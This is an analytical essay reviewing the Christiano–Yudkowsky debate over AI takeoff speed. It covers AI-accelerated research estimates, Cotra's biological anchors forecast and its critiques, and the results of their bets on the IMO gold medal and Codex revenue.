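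These figures put Anthropic close to Christiano's crossover point. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, almost as much as people contribute. But the estimate is very uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. At 1.4, AI would contribute only about a third as much as people do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result.

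Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version of that document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. A factor of two is part of the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

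Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in late 2025, but AI assistance is only one possible explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, becoming about twice as fast. AI agents were still too weak to have caused that change, but OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from the new kind of training behind these models a year later.

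Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this some support, since it dates the earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. It also found no acceleration on a test that allows only five attempts at a program and no outside tools, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such conditions. METR thought that causes other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. The two explanations are compatible, but nostalgebraist's implies that much of the doubling came from a single improvement that will not speed up later ones.

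Takeoff depends most on whether AI's acceleration of AI research compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano's 2021 series implies the same thing, so this need not be a move to Yudkowsky's side. Once doublings take six months instead of twelve, the time left is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. If discoveries get harder at the rate Davidson and Houlden thought most likely (r = 1.2), the same starting point leaves more than four and a half years.

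Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This is some evidence for the shorter estimate, but diminishing returns would be hard to detect in a process that has been running for only about a year.

The most abrupt change is in OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, uses the scores of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. The models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. That is 7.1 times as fast, so nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. Standard scaling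 laws would have suggested a slowdown.

A sudden sharp bend looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than Christiano's, but if AI's growing help had caused it, the line should have curved gradually, since AI did not start helping in February. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research and spare computing power at once. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, which fits this explanation. On this account, the old rate was unusually low and the new one partly reflects catching up. Averaged over the four years to November 2026, the rate is about 0.05 a year, less than a third of the recent one.

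The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The bend is also missing from two broader measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index of METR's own. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of December 5, which tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without an equal gain in what it can do when given time to reason.

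Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishes Anthropic's own curve and makes the related point that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The bend is therefore good evidence that one important part of OpenAI's research suddenly went much better, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement. If AI did cause it, the rate should keep rising as the models improve, whereas if gw is right, the rate should fall back once OpenAI has used up its accumulated research.

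## Extending trends or reasoning from causes: two ways to forecast

OpenAI's pretraining loss improved slowly and steadily for four years, until the trend changed in February 2026. Anyone who extended the trend in January would have been badly wrong by the summer, but nobody had a theory that predicted the change either. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about which kind of failure to worry about more. Christiano relied on trend extrapolation, which assumes that the pattern in a measured series will continue. Yudkowsky preferred a deep model, a theory of the underlying causes that may predict a break in the pattern.

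Christiano, Cotra and Shulman knew that trends break, but wanted specific evidence before predicting that one would. Shulman defended the emphasis on computing power by comparing how much the inputs to AI research had grown. Over the decades, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people by only a few. He thought forecasters should therefore give computing power "pride of place", since it improves AI directly and also lets researchers run more experiments. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a fixed number of researchers still finds new algorithms every year, so ideas can progress quickly even if the workforce grows slowly.

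Yudkowsky thought that curves like these were side effects of deeper causes. Kurzweil expected chips to keep improving at their old rate even after much faster minds arrived, which Yudkowsky called a "bizarre worship of graphs". Yudkowsky started instead from his belief that intelligence searches through possible plans for ones that achieve a result. A smooth curve for some other quantity does not necessarily predict when an AI will be able to do this well enough to take over.

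### Ngo's challenge

Ngo wanted to know why anyone should trust such a theory. People usually come to trust good scientific theories through their advance predictions, so he asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that no such predictions came to mind, and that his model was not the kind that would produce them.

Yudkowsky's fuller answer was that Ngo was holding him to the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the physical world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. People don't judge probability theory by discoveries like that, because it is a tool for reasoning. Yudkowsky put his ideas about goal-directed thinking in the same class as probability theory. He thought that instead of asking whether the abstraction had led to impressive discoveries, Ngo should ask how anyone knows that a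 real AI will resemble it.

Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. He said that because he didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did, hearing that something followed from it was like hearing the investor George Soros say that something followed from reflexivity, his theory that investors' beliefs about markets change those markets. Ngo wanted predictions mainly to tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. He compared this to asking people to bet, which reveals whether they had expected an outcome or only explained it afterwards.

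One reader offered a prediction on Yudkowsky's behalf. If living things behave as rational choice theory describes, a bacterium should trade off energy, amino acids and membrane fats at consistent rates, whichever chemical route it uses. This is a real prediction, but confirming it would teach biologists nothing about how quickly AI will improve.

Ngo had the stronger argument. Mathematicians can prove the theorems of probability, but Yudkowsky had no proof that AI developers would suddenly come upon a general planner. That claim is about the world, so it needs the same kind of support as a claim about planets. Yudkowsky himself also gave credit for advance predictions. He told Ngo that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI, because Amodei had more or less predicted it.

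### Bensinger's argument from computer science

Bensinger distrusted comparisons with earlier technologies because he thought AGI's properties were a question of computer science. He said physics "doesn't care" about human conceptions of impact, so the effect of the first airplane, atomic bomb or AGI depends on how it works. Ngo suggested that history could at least correct people's tendency to expect great leaps. Bensinger replied that guessing which bias was at work would lead to endless dispute, and that it was better to study how the technology itself would work.

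The atomic bomb shows that reasoning from causes can work well. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb made from a few kilograms of uranium-235 could match thousands of tons of ordinary explosive. Their estimate of the smallest mass that would sustain a chain reaction was far too low, at about 600 grams when a bare sphere needs roughly 50 kilograms. But they were right that a uranium bomb could be vastly more powerful than ordinary explosives, and they predicted this five years before the first test, when nothing in the history of explosives suggested it.

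But Frisch and Peierls based their calculation on measurements of how uranium behaves, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for minds. Bensinger is right that computer science determines what AGI will be like, but that doesn't mean anyone in 2021 knew the relevant computer science. Without it, both sides had to use rougher evidence, and Bensinger himself used the rise of humans, which is also a historical comparison.

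Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technology itself. This description fits much of the argument over airplanes and bombs, but it fits less well where the two sides disagreed about something testable, such as whether larger language models would keep improving.

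### Cotra's biological anchors

The longest argument about method concerned a report Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she used biology to get a range of guesses, which she called anchors.

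Her main anchors start from the brain. She estimated that a neural network comparable to a human brain would perform about 10^16 operations a second, and that training it would take about 10^13 examples. If each example requires one second of thinking, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations. If the network has to work for an hour before anyone can tell how well it did, the total is 3,600 times larger. She called this length of time the horizon, and gave each anchor a weight:

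| Anchor | What sets the amount of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, very slow feedback | 15% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has information | 10% |
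| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since brains evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Cotra then projected three trends: the falling price of computing, rising spending on the largest training runs, and better algorithms that reduce the computation a task needs. The forecast date is when the affordable amount of computation reaches the required amount. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

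### Yudkowsky's attack

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on December 1, 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach through a fictional dialogue. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge, and that not knowing any one of these is enough to ruin a forecast. In his view, forecasters can graph the available computing power, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires.

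He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, a forecaster would need to know today's minimum IQ to predict when the world would end.

His main objection to the anchors was that brains and computers use computation in completely different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation seemed more sensible than comparing power use only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

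Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the 2020 report's median of about 2050 because it fit Platt's law. This half-serious generalization, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. When the character representing Open Philanthropy explains that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years, Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering which adjustable number had produced the 30 years.

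He tested that number against the past. At the report's rate, algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. That was plainly false because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, however much computing power they had.

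The test identified a real weakness, and Christiano reported a similar result from chess in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing power than the winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of much more than 1,000, so hardware seems to matter more for reaching the 1995 standard. Software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms could hardly use the extra computing power. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on how hard the target is, and Cotra was forecasting a very hard one.

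Yudkowsky had less success predicting the progress of language models. He mostly suspected that scaling the GPT design up to the size of a brain would improve it little beyond what one would expect of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Nobody has trained a network that large, but companies have gone well past GPT-4, and OpenAI's models were still getting better at predicting text in November 2026.

He declined to give a median date for AGI, though he admitted that he behaved as if it were well before 2050. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's character asks how he can call the report both uninformative and too late. He concedes that the objection is partly fair, but explains that he thinks the method reveals very little about the date, and that he expects AGI sooner than the report does because of his own model. He advised planning for no more than two years of warning.

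### What Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky's chief example of an earlier failed forecast came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010. They had passed it by 2002. Yudkowsky said Moravec also expected strong AI in about 2010, and he used the example to warn anyone who forecasts from biology.

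Christiano thought this was uncharitable and probably a misreading. Moravec had written that the computing power for a humanlike machine would cost $10 million shortly before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would supply it by 2030. The section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Gwern added that Moravec thought researchers needed cheap computing before they could start the work, so AI would follow some time later. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised a failed argument between 1988 and his 1998 writing, but the 40-year heading is in the 1988 book.

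This weakens Yudkowsky's use of the example. By early 2026, most forecasts for AGI lay between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so 2028 looks like a remarkably good guess to have made in 1988. One good guess doesn't validate the method, because many people were making forecasts and some were bound to be close.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered on December 23 that Yudkowsky had criticized assumptions Cotra's report did not make. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to build AGI by training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods, but did not claim they would build it that way. By then, somebody would probably have used that crude route or found a cheaper one, so the date is a soft upper bound on when AGI will arrive. Her report also warned that the model was probably too optimistic about the next few years, when companies might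 lack data or testing, and too pessimistic about the distant future, when they would probably have found another path.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and answered that the crude route might not work at all, in which case it would set no bound. Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would work. This was their most important disagreement, and events have so far favored Karnofsky, since the leading systems still come from training large neural networks with more and more computation.

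He also denied that the report automatically produces Platt's 30 years. His own median was 40 years, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and settled on 15 or less. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past AI forecasts and found that it did not match Platt's law well, though it came closer when he dropped forecasts for dates after 2100. Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had been improving steadily as its power use rose towards that level. Something like that had been happening as AI's use of computation rose towards the brain's.

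The soft upper bound is a good defense of the method but not of the way people used the result. Cotra wrote in the report that its probabilities are most reasonably read as "a rough central estimate", because she thought other considerations roughly canceled the bias towards late dates. A reader who took 2052 as the most likely date was following her advice. One commenter pointed out that the burden of proof differs for decisions, since someone who prepares early for AGI loses less by being wrong than someone who prepares late. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though there were only 10 to 15 years left.

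### Where the forecast went wrong

Alexander (2026) revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published that February. By then Cotra's median looked much too late, and she had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. Alexander used John Crox's comparison of the trends Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. Their assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the measured figure was 200%.

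A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this mattered. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and Cotra gave roughly even odds that 10^35 would be enough for transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Effective compute therefore had to grow by a factor of 10^12:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Correct computing power only | 4.7 times | 18 |
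| Correct algorithms only | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Correct both | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's median was later than the first row implies because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's more detailed model, the model gave a date of 2030.

The table also shows why the strange anchors made less difference than critics expected. At the measured rate, raising the requirement tenfold delays the date by only one year. Alexander calculated that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

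Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Christiano also cited. She assumed a slower rate than the study had found because she expected slower progress on practical tasks than on simple benchmarks. The true rate is still uncertain. Patel and Han's experiments with small language models imply about 90% a year, which would put the crossing in the table after 14 years.

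*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that one wrong number spoiled a good method. It compares the extreme anchors to an economist who tells the prime minister that the Second Coming and the arrival of helpful aliens each have a 10% chance. Even if the two cancel out, the prime minister should stop trusting the economist. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. Alexander's *Open Thread 422* relays another objection, that Cotra estimated how far current algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. She would have gotten much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so the estimate contained little information about the algorithms of 2020. This resembles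 Yudkowsky's complaint that the requirement was unknown.

The two essays also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a change of paradigm. Alexander thinks none has occurred, because reasoning models were too small a change to count. According to the reply, they were exactly what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they brought large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in training. Alexander has the better case, since Yudkowsky's essay predicted that new methods would make brain-sized training runs irrelevant, and reasoning models are large language models with additional training. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it, and that conclusion has held up better than Cotra's median.

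### Testing a view that predicts a sudden end

Most of Yudkowsky's distinctive predictions concern the final stage of AI development, so he has few chances to be proved right before then. If he gives a sudden takeoff a 6% chance each year and a rival gives it 1%, five years without one favor the rival by (0.99 / 0.94)^5, or about 1.3 to 1, which is weak evidence. But the rival also builds up a record of correct forecasts about benchmarks and spending, while a sudden takeoff would prove Yudkowsky right but might leave nobody alive to credit him.

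The asymmetry is unfair to him if people judge the two men by counting successes. An ordinary year that both views predicted gives no reason to prefer either. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expects food from the farmer who has fed it every day, but one day the farmer wrings its neck instead. A chicken that understood farming would have predicted the earlier mornings no better. But it would have needed some evidence about farmers, and Ngo was asking for evidence of that kind.

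In his essay, Yudkowsky said that people whose models can produce a date like 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. Christiano asked the same of him, wishing that Yudkowsky's belief that AGI is strange would lead to some prediction that people could check "before-end-of-days". Yudkowsky could answer that he didn't claim to know the timing. But he did claim to know roughly how the transition would go, and that should also rule some things out.

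Yudkowsky's model did rule out a few developments. In the MIRI logs, the least impressive technology he expected not to see before the end of the world was the ability to copy a strawberry cell by cell. If an AI copied one and life went on, that would be strong evidence against his model. But copying a strawberry this way is so difficult that his prediction is compatible with almost anything that happened between 2021 and 2026.

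Christiano's view is easier to prove wrong, because he expected visible economic acceleration before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Evidence for Yudkowsky's view can therefore build up without a catastrophe. Each year in which AI gets much closer to human ability while world output stays on trend is mild evidence for it, provided that AGI then arrives before output catches up.

### What each method implied for 2022 to 2026

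A careful reader of both sides at the end of 2021 would have had roughly these expectations:

| Question | From trends | From Yudkowsky's theory | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger language models | Steady improvement | Little progress beyond GPT-4 | Faster improvement than before |
| Spending on AI | Rapid growth | Limited without large profits | Rapid growth, ahead of profits |
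| World output | Ordinary growth for now | Ordinary growth until the end | Ordinary growth |
| Date of AGI | Probably around mid-century | Unknown, probably well before 2050 | Most forecasts well before 2050 |

The trend method did best over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

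A small error in a growth rate compounds over decades, so a careful forecaster using trends should have given a wide range of dates. With Cotra's own figures for computing power and algorithms improving by anywhere from 30% to 200% a year, the simplified calculation gives dates from 2033 to 2042. That range would have been a much better guide to planning than a median of 2052.

Yudkowsky's theory implied that people should ignore the 2052 median and prepare for AGI to come sooner, which was good advice. But it gave little help in deciding what to prepare for in the meantime. Someone who relied on it alone would have had no particular reason to expect that over a billion people would be using chatbots by 2026, or that AI companies would raise hundreds of billions of dollars before making a profit.

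## The bets and their results

When Christiano joined the chat on September 14, he offered to bet about 2025 so that it would be clear afterwards who had expected what. Yudkowsky was willing to look for a bet, but it took them until November to find one, which was about a high school mathematics competition.

### Two months of looking

Yudkowsky expected the world to stay ordinary until it suddenly ended, so he seemed unlikely ever to collect on a bet. When Christiano proposed a bet on 10% economic growth, he added that Yudkowsky would not get to win "until doom".

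Christiano had hoped to use revenue as a general measure of what people care about, but he said his main update from his conversation with Yudkowsky was that this would not work. Yudkowsky did not predict that a newcomer would suddenly earn a fortune, even if its AI could end the world, because he expected regulation and general sluggishness to get in the way.

Christiano then asked whether graphs of AI performance would look distinctive as a system reached the core of generality. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had made such graphs jump. Christiano thought it had not, at least not by much. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might also start without a big jump on existing tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were watching, which left the two very little to bet on.

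Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to a bet on Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into a bet where Christiano described how Codex would develop and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Christiano preferred to bet on whether revenue would pass some threshold, because big jumps in value would surprise him but failures would not. They also considered betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps. Both saw ways this could be unfair to Yudkowsky, because slow adoption might hide a jump in ability and competition might keep revenue far below the product's real value.

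People can bet even when they are very uncertain. If Christiano had given a 50% chance that revenue would stay within some range and Yudkowsky had given 25%, both should have been happy to bet at odds between the two. But Yudkowsky would have had to name a probability, which he was reluctant to do because the future is "notoriously hard to predict".

Yudkowsky named some developments that seemed more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect many such programmers either, and thought training would cost that much only after people had faced the danger from AI. He instead offered to put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in a year, or if it otherwise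 became clear that too little time was left. Christiano admitted that paying somebody just before the end of the world was unsatisfying.

### The olympiad bet

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals. In 2019 a group of researchers proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win a gold medal.

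In November 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if AI met the challenge in 2024. Another commenter pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus gave it about an 8% chance by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%. He dropped the challenge's requirement that developers publish the AI's code beforehand, since he was predicting what AI would be able to do.

Christiano first said that an AI gold was significantly more than five years away. He became less confident after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs, and settled on 8%. In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms:

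- Christiano gave less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, to an AI winning gold at the IMO in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025.
- Developers had to build the AI before the contest, and it had to work within the contest's time limits.
- A bronze or silver medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit.
- Christiano separately gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years. Yudkowsky did not bet against this.

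The sixth problem normally counted as the hardest. The third counted instead if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. Christiano chose this rule because he thought problems that need an improvised combinatorial argument would be especially hard for machines.

The stake was reputation, measured in bits. One bit of credit doubles the odds that an observer should give to one forecaster's view over the other's. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so a gold medal was worth log₂(16 / 8) = 1 bit:

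| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1 bit |
| AI does not win gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano | 0.13 bits |

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to raise his forecast, because 32% would have earned Yudkowsky two bits. Yudkowsky did not, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. On average, the bet could not have revealed much. If Christiano's 8% was right, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, so he would have needed about 25 such bets to expect a gain of one bit.

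One reader thought that even a win for Yudkowsky should raise his standing by only about 5%, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man rather than the two models of AI that people really wanted to compare.

Another commenter, an IMO silver medalist who had served on the jury of a harder competition, thought Christiano had overestimated the difficulty of winning gold relative to solving the hardest problem. On the 2015 contest, a specialized program might have scored 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

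### What Christiano said a loss would mean

Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. It might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social facts, rather than slow, smooth scaling, determine the speed of takeoff.

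The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. The second multiplies them by 2.3 and, together with his 8% forecast, implies that he saw about a 13% chance of a gold medal if takeoff was going to be hard and about a 6% chance if it was not.

But he also listed many things the bet would not test. Little money had gone into theorem proving, so a surprise there would not refute his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was almost no trend to extend, and the subject had little economic importance. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

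### July 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They would not have qualified even with one more point. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language and that the systems took up to three days on some of them.

The rule about the hardest problem also mattered a lot in that year's contest. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five contestants solved. But under the rule the third problem counted as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, and AlphaProof failed to solve the third.

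Christiano later gave more detailed conditions for the bet on the page of a prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market's probability of gold was 45% before the 2025 contest. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems. Both models worked without tools or internet access and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

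| Christiano's condition | July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nobody adjusts the system after seeing the problems | Both companies announced results within a week, with no sign of adjustment |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both kept to the limit |
| One final proof for each problem, no partial credit | Five complete proofs each |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | 35 points, exactly the cutoff |

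Olympiad graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists mark its own. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results are hard to compare when companies do not disclose their methods beforehand. For example, a company could try several systems and report only the best one. Christiano's rules prohibited this but gave the benefit of the doubt to companies that announced quickly. The terms were therefore met, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, and Yudkowsky won.

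According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Only one of the two men had to agree for it to resolve, and Yudkowsky does not appear to have claimed the win publicly. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was combinatorics, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held for all four years.

### How much the medal showed about AI

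Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest happened to be a poor test. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The models solved the five problems he rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, which he rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

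AI had already solved problems rated above 25. A Google model had solved one rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the five easier problems required no new ability, and failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI thought the real gain was in reliability, because the models could submit only one answer to each problem and still produced five proofs without a logical gap. No computer could check these proofs automatically, so the models had to check whether each argument was complete.

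This is a good reason for people not to have changed their minds much between June and July 2025, but the bet covered a longer period. In 2021 Christiano thought AI was unlikely to get this far in four years. If people already knew by June 2025 that it nearly had, then much of the evidence against his forecast had arrived earlier. The easy problems did help Yudkowsky, but less than it might seem, because they also raised the cutoff to five complete solutions.

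Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained part of his error. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty because he had competed himself and knew the subject well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. He also said public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

He had also worried that a traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year when 28 points were enough, by solving geometry problems, inequalities and other questions that suit machines. Instead, general language models won gold in a year that required 35. They did so without solving the kind of problem he had considered hardest for them, but they were better at writing proofs than he had expected.

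### Takeoff or timelines

The bet is better evidence about timelines than about takeoff speed, because the two men disagreed about whether AI would reach a certain level by a certain date. AI could have reached that level early through steady improvement or late through a sudden jump.

The last steps toward the gold medal were fairly small. In early 2022 OpenAI's theorem prover solved two problems adapted from past olympiads. DeepMind's systems solved four problems in 2024 with extra time and human help, and the models of 2025 solved five without either. The forum comment *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* claims that METR's time horizons were enough to forecast the medal.

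Arithmetic gives this claim some support. At one doubling every seven months, the 50% time horizon would have grown from an hour in February 2025 to about 98 minutes by July, and olympiad contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem. However, a model with an even chance on each of six problems would solve at least five only 11% of the time, so the medal was somewhat ahead of this trend, but not by years. METR published the trend only in March 2025, so no one could have used it in 2021.

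Some evidence does fit Yudkowsky's view that even well-informed people can fail to see an advance coming. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the result had surprised many people within the company and that it came from newly developed techniques. But two of the best-funded companies in AI achieved the result within days of each other, so it does not look like the work of a small team that had found a secret.

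Christiano's promised move from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff seems too large, given how the medal came about. His promised change on the date of transformative AI seems more reasonable, especially after AI's later successes with open research problems. One reader of the bet wrote in 2025 that people had tended to confuse long timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

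### Codex and the companies that copied it

In a rougher forecast, Christiano suggested that Codex's value might rise quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double every year. Starting from less than $10 million in 2021, five doublings give less than $320 million in 2026.

This was far too low for coding tools in general. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its coding assistant, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. That one product's revenue was nearly eight times Christiano's upper limit, and Anthropic's total revenue has grown severalfold since. Growing from $10 million to $2.5 billion in five years means roughly tripling every year instead of doubling.

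As with the olympiad, the error was mostly in the speed, but the shape of the growth also matters. GitHub Copilot, the first popular product based on Codex, had revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars by 2024. The market for coding tools grew steeply over several years, while Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and passed $1 billion a year in revenue about six months later. The two men would probably have argued about whether the growth of the market or of the single product counted under the bet they considered.

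Yudkowsky deserves some credit. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex or "anime waifus" (animated girlfriends). He also expected jumps in Codex's abilities and expected other companies to imitate it. But he said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, so his predictions ruled out little. Christiano committed himself to predicting continued improvement and was right.

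### Companions, translation and training costs

Yudkowsky expected the animated girlfriends to cause a growing moral panic within ten years and to become a $100 billion industry. The panic started early. Parents have sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to their children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI released an anime companion that same year. The industry is still far smaller than $100 billion, but the forecast runs until 2031.

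In their November 2021 log, Yudkowsky asked Christiano how surprising it would be if one company suddenly produced very good machine translation in 2022. Christiano thought a team of ten competent people might well beat Google Translate if cost did not matter, but he did not expect a complete outsider to do so as cheaply as Google for widely spoken languages. No such outsider appeared in 2022. Translation improved greatly soon afterwards, mainly through general language models from large companies. This fits Christiano's view that important advances come from heavily funded research, though the research was not specifically about translation.

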